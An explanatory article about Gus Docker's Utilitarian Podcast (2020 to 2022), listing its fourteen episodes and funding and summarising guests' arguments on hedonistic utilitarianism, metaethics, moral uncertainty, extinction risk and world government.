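# Gus Docker's Utilitarian Podcast, 2020 to 2022

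## What was the Utilitarian Podcast, and who appeared on it?

The Utilitarian Podcast was an interview show about ethics, consciousness and the long-term future that Gus Docker ran from August 2020 to March 2022. It has 14 episodes, most of them more than two hours long, each with a single guest, usually a philosopher or a scientist. Podcast apps list it as "Utilitarian". In the show's feed, Docker described it as "in-depth conversations about science and philosophy from a utilitarian perspective".

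Docker studied philosophy and computer science at the University of Copenhagen and has been involved in Effective Altruism Denmark, according to the Future of Life Institute's profile *Gus Docker*. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Docker became the host of its podcast in October 2022, seven months after the last episode of the Utilitarian Podcast.

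Utilitarianism, which gave the podcast its name, is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, counting everyone's equally. When deciding whether to tell a lie or support a tax, a utilitarian considers how it would affect everyone's wellbeing and gives no extra weight to friends or compatriots. Docker holds the hedonistic version, in which wellbeing consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain.

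Many of the conversations are about metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean, whether any are true, and how anyone could know them. Neil Sinhababu, a philosopher who came on in 2022, distinguished it from ethics, the study of which acts are wrong. He explained that metaethicists ask whether the wrongness of lying, for example, is an objective fact about the world and, if so, whether people could discover it the way they discover scientific facts.

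Three more terms come up throughout. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. It overlaps with utilitarianism, though a person can want to give money where it helps most without thinking that only wellbeing matters. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential. Longtermists tend to worry about these risks because such a catastrophe would affect every later generation.

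### The episodes

The dates and running times below come from the feed, with odd seconds dropped.

| Date | Guest | Field | Main subject | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 August 2020 | Sharon Hewitt Rawlette | Philosophy | Whether felt pleasure and pain can ground objective moral truths | 1 h 59 min |
| 6 October 2020 | Anders Sandberg | Futures research | How large and how good humanity's future could be | 3 h 0 min |
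| 24 November 2020 | Torbjörn Tännsjö | Philosophy | Utilitarianism and the role of intuitions in ethics | 2 h 50 min |
| 14 December 2020 | Simon Rosenqvist | Philosophy | Whether utilitarianism can guide decisions | 2 h 16 min |
| 30 January 2021 | Andrés Gómez Emilsson | Consciousness research | Why experiences feel good or bad | 4 h 15 min |
| 22 March 2021 | Kent Berridge | Neuroscience | Pleasure and pain in the brain | 52 min |
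| 27 March 2021 | Michael Huemer | Philosophy | How to build a worldview | 3 h 6 min |
| 7 May 2021 | Milan Ćirković | Astrophysics | Extraterrestrial life and its ethics | 3 h 3 min |
| 27 July 2021 | Joseph Carlsmith | Philosophy | Utopia, the brain's computing power, metaethics | 3 h 15 min |
| 21 October 2021 | Krister Bykvist | Philosophy | How to act when unsure which moral theory is true | 2 h 42 min |
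| 21 November 2021 | Magnus Vinding | Ethics and politics | How best to reduce suffering | 2 h 0 min |
| 2 February 2022 | Neil Sinhababu | Philosophy | Metaethics and world government | 2 h 17 min |
| 22 February 2022 | Bryan Caplan | Economics | Open borders and other large policy ideas | 1 h 10 min |
| 11 March 2022 | Samo Burja | Geopolitical analysis | The war in Ukraine | 29 min |

The episodes total about 33 hours and 21 minutes, an average of 2 hours and 23 minutes each. The first and last are 559 days apart, an average of one episode about every 43 days, though Docker followed no schedule. Berridge and Huemer appeared within five days of each other in March 2021, while 86 days passed between Carlsmith's episode and Bykvist's.

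Half of the guests were academic philosophers, from Rosenqvist, who had just finished a doctorate at Uppsala University, to established professors such as Huemer at the University of Colorado. Others came from small, mission-driven organisations. Gómez Emilsson was co-director of research at the Qualia Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies consciousness, and Vinding had co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering. Carlsmith was writing a doctorate at Oxford while working as a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to effective altruism. Docker said in the introduction that the views in the episode were Carlsmith's own.

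Docker tended to ask for the basics first and then raise objections. Right after Sinhababu explained what metaethics is, Docker asked why anyone should care about it. Docker asked Caplan for a short case for open borders, then about the size of the gains, and then why Caplan did not campaign for something more achievable, such as a 25 percent rise in skilled immigration. Docker also defended personal views, telling Sinhababu that the goodness of pleasure is the fundamental value. The show was closer to a long seminar discussion than to a journalist's interview, and it could be demanding. Docker called the Bykvist episode "a nerdy philosophical discussion" and promised to explain unfamiliar terms.

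The first hour or so of the longest episode is a talk that Gómez Emilsson had given to a group at the Centre for Psychedelic Research at Imperial College London. It presents a theory of valence, meaning how good or bad an experience feels to the one who has it. Without the talk, the conversation is about as long as Carlsmith's. The Berridge episode is short because time with him was limited, Docker told a listener on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Docker hoped to bring on more scientists of pleasure and pain, maybe from the same laboratory, but none appeared.

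### Transcripts, money and a change of subject

For its first eleven months, the show was little more than an audio feed and forum posts. With the Carlsmith episode in July 2021, Docker announced a website with full transcripts of selected episodes, paid for by James Evans, and an email address for questions and criticism. For the three episodes of 2022, he put transcripts in the forum posts so that readers could follow or quote an argument without listening to two hours of audio. The Caplan and Burja episodes also had timestamps for each topic.

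In late 2021, Docker received a larger sum from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects that build up the movement. *September-December 2021*, the fund's account of its grants for those months (Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2022), lists $54,000 for his work on the podcast and some equipment. The fund's 68 grants averaged about $36,000. Docker's grant was sizeable for a show run by one person, and not far below the $65,500 that the fund gave a YouTube video maker, mainly as a year's salary.

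Chi Nguyen, who evaluated Docker's application, noted that effective altruism "is not the same as utilitarian thinking" but that the podcast covered topics relevant to both. Nguyen's examples were the Sandberg, Berridge and Rawlette episodes, all from the show's first seven months. It is hard to tell how many of the later episodes the grant paid for, because the fund gave no exact date for its decision and no period for the work. Docker released five episodes from October 2021 onwards, three of them in 2022.

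Those last three episodes came out within 37 days and moved towards politics. Sinhababu's was half about metaethics and half about world government as protection against extinction. Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, talked mostly about immigration, housing, poverty and labour markets, and argued against utilitarianism in a chapter of about nine minutes. About two weeks into the Russian invasion of Ukraine, Docker and Burja, the founder of the firm Bismarck Analysis, discussed sanctions, European rearmament, the military outlook in Ukraine and energy supply. Moral philosophy was not among that episode's listed topics.

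The war may have narrowed that last conversation. Docker had told forum readers that he would record with Burja on 9 March and that they would also discuss underpopulation, but the topics of the half-hour episode released two days later don't include it. When a reader asked what a post on the war had to do with effective altruism, Docker answered that the movement worked on both relations between the United States and China and the avoidance of nuclear war. That is a fair defence of the subject, but it also shows how far the show had moved from its first episode, in which Docker and Rawlette spent two hours discussing whether pleasure is objectively good.

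### What is known about its listeners

Docker's *Utilitarian* received very little feedback in Apple's US store, with one five-star rating and one written review. The reviewer had just finished Rawlette's book and found that the episode on metaethics made it clearer. The podcast tracker Chartable dates the review to 5 October 2020, the day before the second episode came out, so the reviewer was responding only to Rawlette's episode.

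On the forum, one reader of the Carlsmith post had not known that the podcast existed and subscribed immediately. Another, commenting under the Huemer post, praised the Berridge episode and would not have found it without the forum. A third came to the show through Burja and enjoyed the episode, but disputed at some length his prediction of large wars in the Mediterranean. Someone else had added the show to a list of podcasts related to effective altruism. The posts on Ćirković and Vinding drew no comments, and the posts' vote scores ranged from 8 for Ćirković to 34 for Carlsmith.

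So the forum brought in some listeners, but it doesn't show how many people heard the podcast through apps or whether they resembled the few who wrote comments. Nguyen's note on the grant contains no audience figures. Apple's directory still listed Docker's *Utilitarian* in February 2026, almost four years after the final episode.

### How much of it was about AI

Docker mentioned AI in five of the Utilitarian Podcast's 14 episode descriptions, and in most of those episodes it was a small part of the conversation. AI is a central subject on the podcast he went on to host.

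It featured most in Vinding's episode, where it was one of three themes, along with the ethics of suffering and political reform. Docker (2021), in *Magnus Vinding on reducing suffering*, put AI progress in the title of the forum post and added a reading list against "FOOM", a nickname for the idea that an AI could improve itself explosively fast. The Center for Reducing Suffering, Vinding's own organisation, also highlighted all three themes in its summary.

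About twenty topics were listed for Sandberg's episode, and three concerned AI: scenarios for artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking), AI assistants, and the poetry of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released a few months earlier. The other topics ranged from terraforming to mind-uploading. The only AI topic listed for Gómez Emilsson's episode was AI's influence, as part of a discussion of how good or bad experience might be in the far future. Docker says he and Bykvist "briefly touch upon" whether the philosophy and mathematics of moral uncertainty could be useful to AI safety researchers.

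The timestamps for Caplan's episode allow a closer estimate. Automation and universal basic income take up about seven and a half minutes of the 70-minute episode. The next thirteen minutes cover the danger from AI along with nuclear war, totalitarian government, engineered pandemics and betting markets for disasters. A generous count could include Rosenqvist's episode, whose description promises a discussion of consciousness in "humans, animals and machines", but that discussion concerns which things can have experiences, and Docker did not use the term AI for it.

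Docker gave AI more prominence in his forum posts about the episodes than it had in the conversations. Three of the four posts between October 2021 and February 2022 have AI in the title, including the one for Bykvist's episode, where the subject came up only in passing.

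## What did Docker and the guests argue about the basis of ethics?

Docker gave his fullest account of his moral theory in the conversation with Sinhababu in February 2022. He argued that people learn what badness is by feeling pain. The feeling itself supplies the concept, so pain is bad in itself, and pleasure is good in itself for the same reason. In his view, all other moral ideas, such as the rightness of an act, the virtue of a person or the justice of an institution, ultimately depend on pleasure and pain.

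Sinhababu asked what it means, on this view, to call an act wrong. Docker answered that a wrong act is one that won't maximise the balance of pleasure over pain for the rest of the universe's lifetime. He accepted that this makes wrongness "an incredibly difficult thing to know". As an example, he said that "murder is wrong" means that murder will cause much more pain than pleasure. This is looser than his definition, under which an act that causes far more pleasure than pain is still wrong if another act would have done better.

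Docker also hoped that morality could become a science, a hope he called a "mistaken youthful ambition". He wanted to use physics, biology and economics to work out how to do the most good, and then use the answer to decide which research to do first. Sinhababu shared the hope, and blamed its bad reputation partly on fashion and partly on earlier attempts that were bad.

### Rawlette: goodness as a feeling

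Docker said that this theory extended the work of Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, his first guest, and that its core was not original to him. His feed lists the topics but not the guests' answers for her episode and those with Berridge, Gómez Emilsson, Huemer, Tännsjö, Rosenqvist and Bykvist, so this section takes their positions from their published work.

Rawlette first argued in a doctoral dissertation, *Normative qualia and a robust moral realism* (2008), that all positive experiences share a felt quality, and that "goodness" is the only accurate description of it. *The Feeling of Value* (2016) developed this argument into a full defence of moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them. The book also tries to explain where the concept of value comes from and why people so often misapply it.

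Joseph Carlsmith, a guest on the show in 2021, reconstructed the argument in a December 2022 essay. In his reconstruction, a child starts out with no concept of goodness. Hot baths and cookies then feel a certain way, and the child forms a concept of that way of feeling, much as a child who sees red for the first time forms a concept of red. This is the child's concept of goodness. Later the child mistakenly applies it to things outside the mind, such as honesty or freedom, which is like thinking that redness as we experience it is in the tomato. Docker similarly told Sinhababu that a worshipper who has a blissful religious experience may project goodness onto the figure they worship, when it was the bliss that was good.

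Carlsmith thinks that experience supports the argument less than it appears to. A nihilist, who believes that nothing is good or bad, can agree that a hot bath feels good but deny that this feeling is good in the sense that gives anyone a reason to promote it. Rawlette connects the two by defining "good" as that way of feeling, but nobody can check a definition by paying closer attention to how a bath feels. This is a serious problem for Docker too, because he told Caplan that we experience badness directly, and the nihilist will say that we only experience hurting.

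### Sinhababu: feelings that match the world

Sinhababu reaches the same conclusion by a different route. The formal version is in Sinhababu, *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal* (2024), and has three premises:

1. Something is good if and only if it should please every possible being capable of moral feelings.
2. Something should please a being if and only if it makes that being's pleasure accurate.
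3. Something makes pleasure accurate for every such being if and only if it is itself pleasure.

If all three are true, then pleasure is the only good thing.

The first premise is that feelings produce moral judgments. Sinhababu gave the example of someone who remembers making a mean remark 15 years ago. They feel guilty, and the remark looks wrong to them, just as a shirt looks blue. Most philosophers in the field instead tie moral judgment to reasons for action. As evidence against their view, Sinhababu cited the failure of gay conversion therapy. Many participants sincerely believed they ought to have different desires and had every religious and social incentive to acquire them, but the belief didn't produce the desires.

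Docker objected that Peter Singer, the philosopher best known for defending animals, might convince someone by reasoning alone that factory farming is abhorrent, and that person might then stop eating meat. Sinhababu suspected that feelings cause the change even there. In a similar case from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, a woman becomes an activist after seeing a film about mistreated mill workers, but the film first fills her with shock and horror. Sinhababu takes that reaction as a sign that she already had a desire for such things not to happen. This is plausible for the mill workers, but the conversion therapy case generalizes less than he suggests. Sexual orientation may be unusually hard to change, and a moral belief that can't change it might still change what someone eats.

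In the second premise, Sinhababu judges feelings by their accuracy, as we judge sight. He thinks someone who is delighted by a famine isn't feeling as they should, just as someone who sees a trapezoid as a triangle isn't seeing as they should, because both experiences misrepresent the world. He bases morality on feelings rather than actions because actions don't represent anything and so can't be accurate or inaccurate.

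In the third premise, Sinhababu explains what makes something accurate. A picture is accurate when it looks like its subject, and a quotation when it has the same words. Sinhababu argues that pleasure is likewise accurate when it is about something like itself. He gave Docker the example of a future in which everyone lives in an experience machine, a device from a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick that gives its users whatever experiences they like but cuts them off from reality. By stipulation, these people feel a great deal of pleasure. Hope is a pleasant feeling, so hoping for this future matches it. Horror is unpleasant, so a person who feels horror at this future is wrong, and a person who feels nothing is less wrong. Sinhababu calls the goodness of pleasure objective in the sense that all of humanity would be wrong if everyone felt horror at this future.

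He told Docker that this matching claim was the newest part of the theory and the easiest to attack. One objection from the philosophy of mind is that an experience doesn't have to resemble what it represents. Sinhababu concedes this about colour, since a lemon doesn't resemble the experience of yellow, and pleasure may be like colour in this respect. Philosophers called evaluativists hold a similar view. As Broi (2026) explains in *The Subjectivity Argument against the Intrinsic Value of Pleasure*, they think that enjoying a delicious dish represents the dish as good. The enjoyment would then be accurate if the dish is good, even though the dish contains no pleasure. On this view, hope for a hard but honest life outside the machine could be accurate too.

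Broi has doubts about evaluativism, because someone who takes a painkiller wants to get rid of the headache itself, not some damage it represents. Sinhababu's own defence of matching is that if pleasure were accurate about whatever usually causes it, it would be accurate about different things for humans and for aliens, and morality would not be the same for everyone. Matching avoids this, but that is a reason to accept it only for someone who already believes in a universal morality. In the episode, Sinhababu called error theory, the view that there are no moral truths, "very respectable". An error theorist could agree that a universal morality would need something like matching, and conclude that there isn't one.

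### Definition or discovery?

Docker and Sinhababu agreed that pleasure and goodness are the same thing, but disagreed about how anyone could know it. Rawlette considers it a truth about concepts, so a person who denies that pleasure is good in any respect is contradicting themselves. Sinhababu considers it a discovery, like the discovery that water is H2O. Alchemists who thought water was a simple element understood the word "water", so learning its definition would not have corrected their mistake.

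The dispute goes back to the open question argument, which G. E. Moore published in 1903. Moore noticed that "This is pleasant, but is it good?" is a real question. "He is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?" is not, for anyone who knows the words. If "good" simply meant "pleasant", the first question should sound as silly as the second, but it doesn't.

Sinhababu tries to satisfy Moore by giving moral concepts less content. In the episode he proposed that "wrong" means only "an action to be displeased about". On this view, someone who thinks that lies are wrong simply because they are lies is mistaken but not confused about language. He asked Docker why, if hedonism is part of the meaning of moral words, people took so long to notice. Docker replied that we easily confuse the value of an experience with the value of whatever we associate with it, but admitted he had no firm view on who was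 right.

Three weeks later, Docker told Caplan that his own view was analytic, meaning that it was about concepts, "but in a specific way". He said nobody could find it in a dictionary, because the concept of badness comes from the experience of pain. That explains how someone might acquire the concept, but not why Moore's question still seems open to people who have felt plenty of pain. Sinhababu's version is better on this point.

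### Could pleasure be good only because we want it?

Broi also raises a problem for anyone who thinks that pleasure is good in itself. Suppose that pleasure is just a physical or functional state, and that part of what makes it pleasure is that it motivates people to seek or prolong it, as when someone lingers in a warm bath. Pleasure is then, by its nature, something that the person feeling it wants. If nothing else about pleasure could make it valuable, its value depends on that wanting and isn't objective.

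Broi thinks the most promising response is to deny that pleasure reduces to anything physical or functional. Sinhababu could accept this, since he told Docker he was neutral on whether consciousness is physical. Docker would find this harder, since he suggested in the same conversation that a fully natural ethics has to treat experiences as brain states.

Two of Docker's scientific guests worked on questions that bear on this. Kent Berridge is known for separating "liking", the pleasure reaction itself, from "wanting", the pull towards a reward. He and his colleagues found that rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in certain brain regions stopped seeking food and would have starved without tube feeding. The rats still made the facial movements that Berridge treats as a sign of liking when sugar touched their tongues. Electrical stimulation of another region made rats eat more without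 any sign that they enjoyed the food more.

So the pleasure reaction can apparently survive when most of the motivation is gone, which is a problem for the idea that pleasure is motivational by nature. It doesn't refute Broi, because he claims only that pleasure disposes people to act, and brain damage might block a disposition without removing it. A rat's facial expression is also indirect evidence of what the rat feels.

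The symmetry theory of valence, which Andrés Gómez Emilsson presented on the show, would help Docker more if it were true. Michael Johnson, Gómez Emilsson's colleague at the Qualia Research Institute, proposed it in 2016. Johnson assumed that a mathematical object could in principle describe everything about an experience. According to the theory, the more symmetrical this object is, the better the experience feels. Pleasantness would then depend on the experience's structure, regardless of its effect on motivation.

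There was little evidence for this. Docker introduced the theory in January 2021 as "a possible explanation", and encouraged listeners to donate to the institute partly so that it could test the theory empirically. A direct test would require writing down the mathematical object for a real experience, and the theory doesn't supply a way to do that. Researchers can look for symmetry in brain recordings instead, but then they are also testing the assumption that the recordings capture the right structure.

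### Caplan's argument from conscience

Bryan Caplan challenged Docker's utilitarianism more directly than any other guest, with what he calls the argument from conscience. He first distinguished it from the common complaint that utilitarians are hypocrites, who believe that people should give away nearly all their spare money but keep their own. Caplan said that a utilitarian can admit to this hypocrisy and the theory might still be true.

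Caplan looks at the most scrupulous utilitarians he can find, people he would be very surprised to see do anything they thought was wrong. Even they don't give everything away. Since he doesn't think they are hypocrites, he concludes that at some level they don't believe the theory. He argues that keeping spare money doesn't seem to them like killing someone, even if their theory implies that it is.

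Docker first pointed out that trying to maximise all the time might backfire, and that some time off could do more good. His main reply was an analogy with a cosmologist whose theory implies that the universe is enormous and full of planets. He argued that it would be absurd to reject the theory because exploring them all would take too long, and that suffering is likewise bad whether or not we feel up to dealing with it.

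This is a good answer to the complaint that utilitarianism is too demanding. Caplan said he was instead asking whether giving everything away really seems obligatory to utilitarians when they think about it, or whether they are stubbornly deducing it from a theory. The size of the universe doesn't depend on what seems true to cosmologists, but Caplan thinks we can test moral theories only against how cases seem to us.

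Docker could have answered Caplan better with an argument from his previous guest, Sinhababu, who holds that a moral belief can't motivate anyone without an accompanying desire. *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* (2023) gives the example of people who keep eating meat while believing that they are wrongfully harming animals. If Sinhababu is right, a utilitarian's bank balance is weak evidence of what they believe. Caplan chose scrupulous people as his examples to block this reply, since they have an unusually strong desire to do right. But a desire strong enough to keep someone honest may still be too weak to make them give until they are poor. When Docker asked about utilitarians who feel almost oppressed by their own values, Sinhababu described such a conflict, between utilitarianism and love for one's children, and doubted that it can always be resolved.

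### Hitler's suffering and the standing of intuitions

Caplan then offered Hitler's suffering as a counterexample to the claim that all suffering is bad, because it seems good to him. He would punish Hitler even if he knew for certain that nobody would ever find out, so deterrence can't be the reason. Docker replied that such complicated moral reasoning is much less secure than our experience of suffering as bad. Caplan answered that he experiences that pain hurts, but that "it is bad that it hurts" is a separate premise, though a plausible one. He thought it even less plausible that pain is the only bad thing in the universe.

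Docker said he rejects all counterexamples based on intuition but would accept ones based on experience. He described an intuition as an intellectual construct and badness as more like a colour. Caplan asked how a disagreement with a Nazi over Hitler's suffering could resemble a disagreement over the colour of Hitler's clothes, when both sides can see that he is in agony. Docker suggested that the example loses its force if we set aside who Hitler was and imagine that his pain has no further effects. Caplan pointed out that this was a thought experiment, a method Docker had just rejected.

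That charge is fair, but Docker could say that he was only explaining why the intuition misleads people, without treating his own reaction to the case as evidence. Sinhababu argues that whatever process produces most moral beliefs must be unreliable, because many societies have thought genocide right. But he considers introspection reliable about what experiences are like, for example that sounds have volume, and he also trusts the introspective judgment that pleasure is good. Carlsmith's nihilist would object to the last step, because volume is part of what a sound is like, while philosophers still dispute whether goodness is part of what pleasure is like in more than a descriptive sense.

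Docker told Caplan that he had already argued about intuitions with Michael Huemer "for hours". In *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005), Huemer defends the principle that it is reasonable to assume things are as they appear unless there are grounds for doubt. He argues that perception, memory and moral intuition all depend on this principle. On this view, Docker's conviction that pain is bad is an appearance that counts as evidence, but so is the appearance that Hitler deserves to suffer, and Docker needs a specific reason to dismiss the second.

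Another inconsistency came up when Docker said his interest in utilitarianism was partly an attempt to predict what people will find ethical in a hundred years. Caplan asked whether he would change his mind if betting markets forecast that people would disagree with him. Docker said it would lower his confidence. Caplan replied, "Moral counterexamples don't, but a prediction market's counterexample would sway you somewhat."

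Docker said that Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, had anticipated many of today's moral concerns. He argued that if this counts in favour of the theory, failed predictions should count against it. Caplan replied that history had often gone the other way, and his main example was the communist seizure of farmers' land. Docker then narrowed his claim, saying he would be less confident in utilitarianism if humanity became better informed and more rational and then rejected it. Caplan suspected that this was circular, because Docker would refuse to call such people rational. Docker thought he could define rationality independently.

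Docker's concession seems to conflict with his own position. Those future people would presumably reject utilitarianism because it seemed wrong to them, yet he gives no weight to how it seems to people now. He might answer that better-informed people would have fewer confusions to project onto the world, so their agreement would be better evidence of what experience is really like, but he didn't make that argument to Caplan.

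Torbjörn Tännsjö's work on the repugnant conclusion shows another way for a utilitarian to respond to an intuition that conflicts with the theory. Ten billion people with 100 units of wellbeing each have a trillion units in total. Two trillion people with one unit each, whose lives are barely worth living, have twice as much. If only the total matters, the second world is better, which most people find hard to believe. Tännsjö accepts that it is better, and argues that even comfortable people in rich countries live, on the whole, not far above the level at which life stops being worth living. The second world would then be much like ours, and he thinks we find it repugnant because we imagine something far worse. His argument depends heavily on that bleak estimate of ordinary life, which many people would dispute for their own lives.

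### Acting without knowing enough

Docker defines an act as wrong if some alternative would have produced a better balance of pleasure over pain for all time. On this definition, what anyone should do today depends on effects millions of years away. A small delay in traffic can change which children are born, and so who lives in every later generation. In his doctoral dissertation, Simon Rosenqvist partially defends hedonistic utilitarianism against the objections that such a theory can't guide anyone and that it conflicts with our intuitions.

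Utilitarians often reply that a theory can be right about what makes acts wrong without being a good method for deciding what to do. People can go by the consequences they have reason to expect, and treat the rest as equally likely to be good or bad. This works for random effects, but it is less convincing when there are conflicting reasons to expect large effects in both directions, as with a policy that would change how fast a population grows.

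Krister Bykvist works on uncertainty about morality. The central proposal of *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which he wrote with William MacAskill and Toby Ord, is to weight what each moral theory implies about an act by how likely the theory is to be true. Suppose someone is 60 percent confident in utilitarianism and 40 percent confident in a theory that forbids lying. A particular lie is mildly good by the first theory, say +10, and seriously wrong by the second, say −50. The weighted value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 50 = −14, so this person shouldn't lie, even though they think utilitarianism is probably true.

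The sum only makes sense if ten points in one theory are worth the same as ten points in the other, and it is often unclear what could make that so. Some theories only rank the options, without assigning amounts. For those, the authors suggest treating the theories like voters in an election, with more votes for the more probable ones. Docker and Bykvist also discussed whether the whole approach leads to an infinite regress. Someone unsure which moral theory is true may be just as unsure which rule to use for handling that uncertainty, and would then need another rule to choose between the rules.

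## What did the guests say about the long-term future, extinction and AI?

Docker believed that only pleasure and pain matter, and on that view it matters a great deal how many beings will ever live. According to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Docker's second guest, Anders Sandberg, had spent years on a book called *Grand Futures*, about how good the future could be and how much humanity might achieve. Docker gave their October 2020 episode the same title, and the two returned to the subject in the Future of Life Institute's *Anders Sandberg on Grand Futures and the Limits of Physics* (2022).

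Docker's notes for the 2020 episode list topics without answers. One is exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows before anyone can build it. Sandberg had already done this with Stuart Armstrong in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), which describes a civilisation that takes Mercury apart to build solar collectors around the Sun. About six hours of the Sun's output would then be enough to launch self-copying probes towards other galaxies. Because the universe is expanding, slower probes could never catch up with the more distant galaxies. The probes could reach about 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light and more than 4 billion at 99 percent of it. The plan needs no new physics, but the machines would have to still work after millions of years in space.

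In May 2021 Docker discussed alien life with Milan Ćirković, an astrophysicist at the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade. Their topics included the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying the number of stars by the chance of each step towards intelligent life. Plausible guesses for these values give many civilisations, but nobody has seen one. This puzzle is known as the Fermi paradox.

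Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), attribute the paradox to the use of single best guesses. Suppose there are 100 billion stars and nine steps to a civilisation, each with a 1 in 10 chance. That gives 100 civilisations on average and practically no chance of an empty galaxy. Now suppose that all anyone knows is that each chance lies between 0 and 0.2. The average is still 100, but the galaxy is empty about 21 percent of the time, because a few very low values make the product tiny. If humanity is alone and dies out, nobody else will fill the universe with happy lives.

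Docker notes in the feed that he and Ćirković also discussed the risk of spreading suffering through the universe. On Earth, many animals produce far more young than can survive, and most of the young die soon after birth. Settlers who brought such ecosystems to lifeless planets could create more pain than pleasure, even if they were happy themselves. A hedonist therefore can't tell from the size of the future whether it will be good.

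### Utopia and the computing power of a brain

Joseph Carlsmith is optimistic about how good the long-term future could be. He has argued in writing that people's best experiences prove that life can be at least that good, and that much better must be possible. The human brain runs on about 20 watts and its signals travel at a few hundred metres per second at most, both far below physical limits.

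Carlsmith distrusts detailed plans for utopia. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which apes consider evolving into humans and look forward mainly to having more bananas. He acknowledges that utopian movements have ended in purges, and concludes that people today should protect the possibility of utopia and leave its design to wiser successors. He sees one way he could be wrong about how good utopia would be, which is that humans might not value anything so different from what they know.

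Docker also asked him about the brain's computing power. Carlsmith estimated it in FLOP/s, or basic arithmetic operations per second, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). His main method starts with the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce each signal's effect, matching the brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

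Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's abilities, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 10²¹. A chip costing about $10,000 at the time could already do about 10¹⁴. But he warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on any of this, and that his figures cover only running the right software, which may be very hard to create. Training also takes far more computation than running. One image classifier needed about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture and about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

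### Why Docker expected the danger to come from people

Docker told Neil Sinhababu that the main extinction risks are man-made, such as engineered pandemics, AI and nuclear war. He reasoned that humanity has survived for some 200,000 years, so the yearly risk from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes must be low.

Arithmetic supports his claim. If the natural risk were 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years would be 0.9999 to the power of 200,000, or about 2 in a billion. A risk of 1 in 100,000 a year is harder to exclude, since humanity would still have about a 14 percent chance of surviving that long. But that risk is only about 0.1 percent per century.

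Two of Docker's guests had published a reason for caution. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom point out that nobody can look back on a catastrophe that would have prevented their own existence. Everyone who checks will find that their species has survived, however dangerous its past was, so the record may understate that danger.

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall reply to this in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). If natural risks were high, few species would last long, so most observers would live early in their species' history. Humanity's 200,000-year survival is therefore still evidence of low risk, unless observers who can ask the question take about that long to appear. They also compare their result with the extinction rates of other mammals, because our existence doesn't depend on those species' survival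 in the same way. They conclude that the natural risk of human extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000.

This supports only half of Docker's claim. A low natural risk doesn't mean that man-made risks are high, and the record contains almost no evidence about technologies that are a few decades old or don't exist yet.

### Would a world government make humanity safer?

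Sinhababu thinks extinction risk is a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and everyone ends up worse off. He gave the example of sewage in cities, where everyone produces waste that can make others ill. Cities became livable once governments made people pay for pipes. He similarly wants a universal regulator to stop anyone from risking everyone's lives.

He imagined a regime like North Korea's considering a project with a 50 percent chance of a large strategic advantage, a 49 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. The regime might go ahead, because it would keep all of the advantage while the rest of the world shared the danger. Over 100 independent gambles of this kind, the chance of extinction is about 63 percent (1 − 0.99^100). It passes 50 percent at the 69th gamble, or at the 693rd if the risk each time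 is 1 in 1,000.

Sinhababu didn't take the threat of an authoritarian world government very seriously. He argued that nuclear weapons prevent any one power from conquering the others, and that nationalists can't win over the world because people in Russia and China, for example, have no reason to support each other's nationalism. He thought democracies could form alliances much more easily. Once those alliances included nearly everyone, he would have them offer the remaining authoritarian rulers wealth and celebrity, for themselves and their descendants, in return for giving up power and their nuclear weapons.

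Docker doubted that the public would tolerate a North Korean dictator living as a star. Sinhababu answered that countries have made deals with bad people before, and Docker agreed that such a deal would be worth making. Docker was more worried that giving up nuclear weapons would also remove the check that had kept any one power from ruling everyone. Sinhababu replied that citizens with a secret ballot would vote out an oppressive government, and that no ethnic group would be large enough to dominate a world electorate.

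Docker then described an agency that reads everyone's messages to catch people designing deadly viruses. It keeps widening its definition of danger to protect its budget, until the government uses it to silence critics. Sinhababu proposed making several bodies share the power and check each other's work, but admitted that he had no immediate solution if an agency did this secretly. That is a large gap in the plan, because secret surveillance could undermine the elections he relies on. The buyout has a similar weakness, because a ruler who has handed over his weapons can't force the new government to keep its promises.

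Sinhababu accepted these risks because he thinks the alternative is worse: "If we don't go for world government, we don't survive the centuries." Docker remained undecided. He also worried that a single government would leave no rival systems to learn from. Sinhababu answered that towns and regions could still experiment with everything except the prevention of global disasters.

Bryan Caplan rejected the idea three weeks later. He thought unification would take a third world war, and that three such wars would be a lucky outcome. He noted that there are far more countries now than 50 years ago. He said the United Nations agrees on very little because it includes nearly everyone. NATO achieves more by being selective, he said, but makes enemies of those it leaves out. He gave Ukraine as an example, and the episode came out two days before the Russian invasion.

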